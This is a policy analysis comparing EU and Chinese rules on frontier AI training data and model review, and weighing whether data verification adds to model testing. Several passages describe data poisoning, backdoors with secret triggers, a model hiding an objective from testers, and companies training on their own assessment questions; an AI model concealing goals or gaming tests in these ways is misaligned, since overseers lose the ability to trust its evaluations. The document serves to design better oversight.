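Training data is a small part of the Code's safety rules. ALLAI lists filtering and cleaning the data among the possible safety measures, alongside releasing a model in stages and making its written reasoning open to inspection. A developer could rely on other measures and leave dangerous material in the data.

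The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer has two days if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Three articles of the Act give it most of its powers over models.

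*Article 91* lets the European Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) requires that documentation to cover the type and provenance of the training data and how the developer cleaned and filtered it. These requirements go further than the public summary of training content. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

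**Evaluation.** The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to assess compliance or when it is investigating a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access it can require, including the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This access can be as broad as that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging of what the testers do, which helps keep test questions secret.

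The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Before appointing them, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence but could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, because many of them work with developers.

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found, and can also ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the July regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission must first find a risk of serious damage and evidence that, on its face, shows the developer has broken the Act.

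The European procedure for fines gives companies more protection than Anthropic had under the American order against Fable 5. A company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can see the documents they are based on. That period does not apply to urgent measures, so a European shutdown could also be sudden.

### Whether these powers reach the training data

The Commission can clearly demand records about training data, but its right to the data itself is less certain. The July regulation lists the kinds of access that developers may have to provide. The list does not mention datasets, and a dataset is not obviously part of a model. But the list is open-ended, and some of a developer's employees can presumably open the training data. Article 91 also covers any additional information that the Commission needs.

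Suppose a developer reported that it had removed documents about biological weapons from its training data, and the AI Office wanted to search the data to check. The office could argue that it had no other way to assess the claim, and the developer could answer that a description of the filter and its error rate was enough. The outcome would probably depend on whether tests of the model had given the office reason to doubt the claim.

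The Commission has already used its power to demand information, sending requests about copyright and safety in August 2026. It can carry out an evaluation to check compliance only if the information it obtains this way is insufficient, but it can investigate systemic risk without meeting that condition.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the law postponed some duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change the rules for general-purpose models or the August enforcement date.

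Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Office is now the sole supervisor of any AI system developed by the same company or group as its underlying model. The office also supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. For frontier developers, the main change is that a chatbot they build on their own model can no longer have a different supervisor from the model.

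According to the law's recitals, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, the office needs the powers of a national product regulator over these systems, including the power to demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. The recitals also call for enough permanent technical staff but give no number.

The AI Office does not supervise everyone who uses these products. A hospital that buys a chatbot remains under national supervision, even if the AI Office supervises the chatbot's developer. The hospital and the national authorities would therefore be responsible for checking the patient records that the chatbot reads.

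### China's filing system

A company must file a generative AI service with the authorities before launching it to the Chinese public. The rules mainly target services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a document from China's cybersecurity standards committee also known as TC260-003, set out the safety assessment that companies submit when they file:

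1. The company builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and several banks of test questions.
2. It checks its data sources, samples the training data and tests the model's answers.
3. It marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and attaches evidence.
4. If it did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people in charge of the safety and legal parts sign the report.

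The company could also hire an outside assessor. If it failed a requirement, it could describe an equally effective measure or a plan to comply later. TC260-003 does not specify whether the authorities should accept a filing that meets only some of the requirements.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. Its text, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), keeps nearly all the numbers but applies some of them more widely:

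| Check | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful or "unhealthy" content in a data source | At most 5% | At most 5% |
| Human check of training data | At least 4,000 items from the whole collection; 96% must pass | At least 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video; 96% must pass |
| Machine check of training data | At least 10% of the whole collection; 98% must pass | At least 10% of each type of data; 98% must pass |
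| Test of the model's answers | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000; 90% must pass | Same numbers; the bank must cover every medium and language the service offers |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500; at least 95% refused | Same numbers, with the same wider coverage |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500; at most 5% refused | Same numbers, with the same wider coverage |

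The 5% limit applies to each source before the company filters the data, while the pass rates of 96% and 98% apply to the filtered data. The new standard includes the 5% limit and the 90% pass rate for answers in its main text, but lists the sample sizes and refusal rates in an appendix marked "for reference", so those may be less strict than they look.

An item passes if it contains none of the risks on the standard's list. The list has 31 kinds of risk for a model's answers, 29 of which also apply to training data. They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health. A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse every political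 question.

The data rules also cover where the data comes from. A company must keep records of what it collected, follow the licences of open datasets, obey websites' bans on copying, and have contracts for data it buys. Sellers must provide evidence of the data's source and quality. If the company trains on what users type, it should have a record of their permission.

### What the Chinese numbers can establish

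The human check of training data is a reasonable way to measure common problems. A sample of 4,000 items passes if no more than 160 are bad. The sample would pass about 0.2% of the time if 5% of the data were bad, and almost always if 3% were bad. At a minute per item, one person could read the sample in under two weeks.

But a collection of a billion documents could pass the check with 20 million that both people and software would reject. This may be acceptable to a regulator that wants less pornography or political criticism in the data as a whole. The check is little help against data poisoning, where about 250 planted documents can be enough to change a model. The machine check covers 10% of the data, so it would probably include about 25 of those documents. Software looking for the listed risks might not recognise them, and even if it did, 25 bad documents would not make the collection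 fail.

Under a much stricter rule in the reference appendix, an assessor samples at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and every sampled item containing personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. If one item in 1,000 contained personal information without either, a sample of 4,000 would pass about 2% of the time. A company that trains on ordinary web pages could hardly meet this rule unless officials interpreted the other legal grounds broadly.

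The refusal test is also weak by the standards of frontier safety. A model can answer one in 20 of the questions it should refuse and still pass. At that rate, an attacker who asks 20 independent questions has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The standard's test of the model's answers counts what the model produces before any filter acts on it, so the finished service may be safer than the score suggests.

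Companies write their own test questions, which is a larger problem. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. It does not require a separate bank for the official test, so a company could train its model on the questions it will later use for its assessment. The required monthly updates would reduce this contamination only if the new questions differed enough from the old ones.

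### From content control towards security

The two Chinese documents treat frontier risks differently. TC260-003 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The main requirements of the 2025 standard omit that passage, and the list of 31 risks does not name these dangers, although some could count as endangering national security.

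The 2025 standard has more on the security of the model itself. Companies must regularly look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and deal with any they find. An assessor checks that the company has a method and has kept records of using it, but this would not establish that the method works. Companies must also monitor what users and programs give the model, to catch injection attacks and attempts to steal data.

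Some Chinese experts want to go further. A study by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, which would fill the largest gap in the filing system. The study does not represent any government's position.

### Who checks, and what they verify

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
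| Main purposes | Preventing large-scale harm; protecting copyright and other rights | Controlling content; also protecting personal data, intellectual property and security |
| Who does the first check | The developer | The company or an assessor it hires |
| What officials receive | A report on the model before release, and data records on request | A safety assessment with the filing |
| What someone measures in the data | No fixed measurement | The share of unlawful content in samples |
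| What someone measures in the model | Systemic risks, by methods the developer chooses | Unsafe answers and refusals, against fixed pass rates |
| What officials can verify themselves | The model, with access up to an employee's level | Samples, records and answers, using the methods in the standard |

China's rules demand more on data, since someone has to inspect the items, not just describe them. The EU has stronger powers to examine a model, including its weights. Neither system requires evidence that a model was trained only on the declared data. A Chinese assessor can read a company's records of the data it used, but the company wrote them. The EU's documentation rules also rely on the developer's account unless the Commission investigates.

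### Criticisms of the European rules

One criticism is that the EU relies too heavily on companies to examine themselves, since a developer chooses the tests, judges the results and writes the report. CSET nevertheless thinks the Code goes far beyond current industry practice and could improve safety if developers adopt it widely. The Commission also has the right to repeat the tests, which gives developers a reason to be honest, provided the Commission has the staff to do so.

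The rules on data and safety are also poorly connected. The European Commission describes the public summary of training data mainly as a way to help copyright owners and others with legal rights, while the safety rules make data filtering optional. A developer could comply with both without anyone searching the data for dangerous material. The best defense of these rules is that safety depends on what a model can do, and a developer may have better ways to control that than filtering. This defense is weaker for open models than for closed ones, because users can remove an open model's other safeguards.

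The Act protects the information that developers submit about systemic risks, including trade secrets, so outsiders may not be able to judge whether the AI Office has responded well to a worrying report. Publishing the whole report could help attackers, but the office could publish its conclusions without the dangerous details.

### Criticisms of the Chinese rules

The most serious objection to the Chinese rules is that they treat censorship as safety. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a translation of a draft standard on training data, notes that the standard's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A foreign user therefore learns little from a successful filing about whether a model is dangerous, and honest political writing may count against a dataset. The rules also cover discrimination, privacy and copyright, which many other countries regulate.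 A democratic government could copy the sampling methods and record-keeping without copying the list of forbidden content.

It would have to change the numbers as well, because a 2% allowance makes no sense for instructions on building weapons.

CSET also doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the Standardization Administration of China text, given fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release models. This doubt is most convincing for the rules on consent and copyright, which would exclude much of the web from training data if officials applied them literally. The sampling rules are easier to follow, and a company that wants to launch has a strong reason to comply with them.

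TC260-003 recommended that companies publish a summary of the intellectual property in their data and answer outsiders' questions about how they had used it. An author might have learned from the answers whether a company had trained on a particular book, which the European summary cannot show. The newer 2025 standard requires a channel for copyright complaints but drops the useful recommendation to answer such questions.

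## Whether review can complement data verification without replacing it

Even where rules cover both models and training data, a reviewer may have a good test result and an unproven claim about the data, and has to decide what to conclude from the two together. There are three broad positions on this:

- A good enough test of the finished model makes its data irrelevant to safety.
- Officials must verify the data first, because tests come too late.
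- Testing and data verification each give evidence that the other cannot.

### Who holds these positions

American practice comes closest to relying on tests alone. Executive Order 14409, the White House order of June 2026, gives the government access to models but not to data. Sexton's proposal for compulsory review would assess whether a model is safe to release, also without checking the data. Neither text contains an argument that data is irrelevant.

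Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that frontier AI laws exist to prevent mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, so they should concentrate on models capable of causing them and leave privacy, discrimination and misuse of data to other laws. This is sensible for privacy but works less well for data poisoning, because a behaviour that someone planted in the training data could itself cause the kind of disaster that frontier laws aim to prevent.

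Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that risk comes from a model together with the data it encounters in training or use, and that policy has neglected the data. One of their examples is a model with 170 million parameters that outlines objects in images. It scored 81.7 on a standard benchmark, while a Google model with 3 billion parameters scored 73.4. This is a good argument against judging danger by size, but testing the two models was enough to show which was better, without inspecting their data. Gupta and colleagues also want careful measurement of capabilities, so they don't hold that data must always come first.

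Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* treats the origin of the data, and how well it matches the intended use, as the most reliable sign that a system suits its purpose, but a system that suits its purpose can still be dangerous.

Support for acting on data before training is strongest in biology. According to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, more than 100 researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting endorsed data controls to keep AI from helping develop bioweapons. The paper proposes five levels for classifying pathogen data.

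Several authors want both safety review and data verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that isolated tests of models cannot verify all of a company's safety claims. Data & Society calls for audits, impact assessments and data protections throughout AI development and use, but proposes no method for verifying training data. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes review, in which companies and governments exchange information, from accountability, which also requires standards and independent evaluation.

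These authors mostly argue that tests leave something out. To justify a second check, they also need to show that the two checks answer different questions and tend to fail in different cases, and that the second is worth the resources it takes.

### Do the checks answer different questions?

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures what a model does, from verification, which establishes whether claims about the model are true. It still groups them in one category because laws often treat them together.

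The strongest objection is that a model's cyber or biological danger depends only on its capabilities. A model that can break into a company's network is just as dangerous whether it learned from hacking manuals or programming textbooks. This is right whenever a test brings out the dangerous ability. Even Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that tests of behaviour are enough to show that a capability is present.

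The objection is weaker when the model does nothing alarming. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model hiding an objective during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. A reviewer then needs another kind of evidence. Data is one source, but they would look inside the model instead, for example by comparing its internal activity before and after a stage of training.

How much data verification adds to a safety review depends on the danger. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after filtering, so reviewers could infer little about what a model can do from proof that its developer had deleted hacking material. Data verification is more promising for biology, where the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions about the removed subject.

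Someone also has to decide which material is dangerous. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), a researcher named Pannu says that there is no expert-backed guidance on which biological data poses meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess. An inspector could verify that a developer had removed everything on its list without learning whether the list identified the dangerous material correctly.

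### Do they fail in different cases?

A test can miss a secret trigger in a model, and an inspector can overlook the training documents that planted it. These are different mistakes, which gives some reason to expect each check to catch cases the other misses.

But the checks can also share a cause of failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this matters for AI safety methods in general. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they all fail in the same cases, the chance is still 10%, the same as with one method.

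Engineers faced this problem long before frontier AI. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a safety system whose makers had tested the software and formally verified it against its specification. In one plausible example, adding the verification cut doubt about the system by two-thirds. But a mistake in the specification could also mislead the people judging the test results, so the two kinds of evidence were not independent.

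The list of dangerous material could play the same role for an AI model. If the experts who write it forget a technique, the filter leaves that technique in the data and the testers never ask about it.

Littlewood and Wright also found that an entirely favourable second result can sometimes lower overall confidence. Something similar could happen if an inspector searched a billion web pages for weapons material and found none, because the most likely explanation might be a faulty search. If the testers had used the same search terms to write their questions, their favourable result would also become less convincing. Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether this happens in practice.

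Some data may get past both checks because its effect is hard to foresee. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a business-skills dataset that looked like ordinary training material but made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. In the paper's own experiment, machine-learning researchers who read training data correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier model was correct in 86%, so AI inspectors might do better than people.

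### What overlap does to the numbers

Suppose that 5% of models have a planted behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a secret phrase appears. A test catches 30% of these models and a data check catches 40%, and neither ever raises a false alarm. If *m* is the share of planted behaviours that get past every check used, the chance that a model that has passed is nevertheless bad is

0.05*m*/(0.05*m* + 0.95).

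With the test alone, *m* is 0.7. If the two checks fail independently, *m* is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. The table gives the results for 1,000 models, of which 50 are bad.

| Checks used | Bad models among those that pass | Chance that a model that passes is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | 35 of 985 | 3.6% |
| Data check only | 30 of 980 | 3.1% |
| Both, with independent errors | 21 of 971 | 2.2% |
| Both, if the data check catches everything the test catches | 30 of 980 | 3.1% |
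| Both, if clues in the data help testers catch half of what the data check missed | 15 of 965 | 1.6% |

If the two checks' errors are independent, using both nearly doubles the number of bad models caught, from 15 to 29. Even then, about one in 46 models that pass both would still be bad, so passing both is far from proof of safety. If the errors overlap completely, the test adds nothing to the data check.

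The figure in the last row is invented to illustrate a real effect. Egler and colleagues' AI auditor also detected more harmful models when it adapted its tests to the training data.

If the data check wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, it would flag about 48 of them, along with the 14 bad models that the test had missed. A reviewer who treated every flag as proof would then be wrong more than three times out of four.

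### Is the second check worth its cost?

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of audit and gives rough, very uncertain cost estimates. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months testing a system and take the company's word about training, which costs about $300,000 to $600,000. At the next level, they also see some of the training data and samples of the training logs, which takes months and costs about $1 million or more. Auditors would see all the training data only at the two highest levels, which are not yet feasible and could cost several million dollars a year.

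Suppose a data check costs $1 million per model and one planted behaviour in ten would cause $1 billion of damage. If the check's errors are independent of the test's, it catches 14 bad models in every 1,000 that the test misses. That prevents an average of $1.4 million of damage per model, which is more than the check costs. If it catches everything the test catches but only five more per 1,000, the benefit falls to $500,000 per model, which is less than the check costs. These inputs are guesses, but the example shows that the value of adding a data check depends heavily on how much its errors overlap with the test's.

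Critics could also say that the money would be better spent on more testing. Littlewood and Wright raise the same question about software, asking whether a budget is better split between proof and testing or spent on one larger test. More testing may well be the better choice for measuring hacking ability, but it would do little to reveal a secret trigger.

An auditor who works for several companies might carry trade secrets about one developer's data to another, and privacy law may restrict who can see some datasets. GovAI suggests vetting evaluators, supervising them, limiting what they take off site and writing cooling-off periods into their contracts.

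The American framework already promises confidentiality and intellectual property protection when developers share unreleased models, and the government could offer the same terms for data. Those terms would not satisfy a developer who distrusts the government itself. That distrust is a strong objection to handing over a whole dataset, but a much weaker one to showing an inspector a few samples and proof that a filter ran.

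### One claim and four possible results

Suppose a developer says it removed documents about making viruses more transmissible from a model's training data. Its filter deleted 20,000 of them. An inspector confirms that the filter examined all the data used in the training run, and finds in trials that it misses 5% of such documents. The claim counts as verified, although about 1,000 of the documents probably remain.

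A claim of complete removal would be much harder to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) aims to make rules covering 90% of a frontier model's training data checkable, but not necessarily rules covering 100%, because a developer could break a 100% rule with a small amount of computing power.

Testers then switch off the model's safeguards and give it tasks in this field, with and without relevant scientific papers in the prompt. The model passes if it gives no substantial dangerous help.

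If the model passes review and the developer's claim about its data is verified, the reviewer can conclude that the model is probably weak in this field and has an explanation for the weakness other than deliberate concealment. That is the best available case for release, but the model may not stay weak. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work in which further training on excluded viral genomes improved some dangerous abilities of Evo 2, a biological model. The paper therefore measures how much computing power it takes to restore what filtering removed. A reviewer should want that figure before a developer publishes a model's weights.

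Passing the review does not verify a developer's claim that it kept dangerous documents out of the training data. The model may be weak in the relevant field, or it may be withholding dangerous knowledge. The developer may also have removed the knowledge without removing the documents. For example, some researchers confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model's weights during training and delete that part before release.

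The reason the claim is unverified also matters. If the records are merely missing, the reviewer can still rely on the test for the tasks it covered. If the records show that the developer never ran the filter, the reviewer should also doubt the developer's other statements, including what it said about which version of the model it gave the testers.

**The model fails although the claim is verified.** The developer told the truth about its filter, but the model is still dangerous. If the model fails only when testers supply scientific papers, restricting its access to such papers may help. If it fails without them, its knowledge may come from the remaining 1,000 documents or from general biology. In either case, the verified claim does not justify releasing the model.

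**The model fails and the claim is not verified.** The failed test is reason enough to hold the model back, even before the reviewer settles the dispute about data. But the right fix depends on whether the documents were in the training data. If they were, retraining without them might solve the problem. If the developer had already removed them, it needs to find a different fix.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that pre-release review is reasonable in principle and proposes a fixed set of outcomes, each with written reasons. Two of them suit a model that passes its test but has an unverified data claim: release with conditions, or a limited delay while the developer produces more evidence. Conditions may be enough for a closed model, which the developer can withdraw, but a delay is safer for an open-weight model.

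### What a combined process would require

| Stage | What the process would require | What agreements or laws already allow or require |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Records of sources and filters, and a published fingerprint of the data | EU law requires records of provenance and filtering; any developer can publish a fingerprint voluntarily |
| During training | A log of the data used, with samples for an inspector | Companies can give embedded evaluators this access if they choose |
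| Before staff use the model | Tests based partly on what the inspector found | Developers can arrange these with embedded evaluators or government testers |
| Before public release | Tests with safeguards on and off, and a comparison of the data with its fingerprint | American and British agreements allow the tests; developers can add the comparison |
| After release | Incident reports, logs of input data, and new checks after significant retraining | EU, California and New York law require incident reports |

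Almost all of this is lawful today if the developer agrees, but reviewers mostly lack the power to require it. Shen and colleagues note that fully validating the quality of training data often takes more access than existing policy requires developers to give.

A few laws come close to requiring both safety review and data verification. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and the AI Office can demand records about the data. According to GovAI, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. If a framework relies on data filtering, the auditor might ask for evidence of it. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* adds that California and New York require transparency reports that include assessments of a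 model's risks, but developers write these reports themselves.

A review of up to 30 days is too short for a proper data check, so the developer would have to publish its fingerprint before training, and an inspector would have to do most of the work during training. In the final weeks, the reviewer would only need to confirm that the records matched and that the testers had the right model.

The testers and the data inspectors should begin separately, each with their own list of dangers, so that neither copies the other's omissions. They should then exchange findings and run a second round of tests. This takes longer than having one team do everything.

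De Mooy also wants a maximum length for reviews, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This limit would protect developers from endless requests for more data, but it would also reward them for producing records slowly unless the review period began only when the records were complete.

Checks after release would help with the next model too. De Mooy points out that AI agents increasingly shape the data that developers use to train later models. A log of what an agent read and wrote could therefore also serve as a provenance record for a future dataset.
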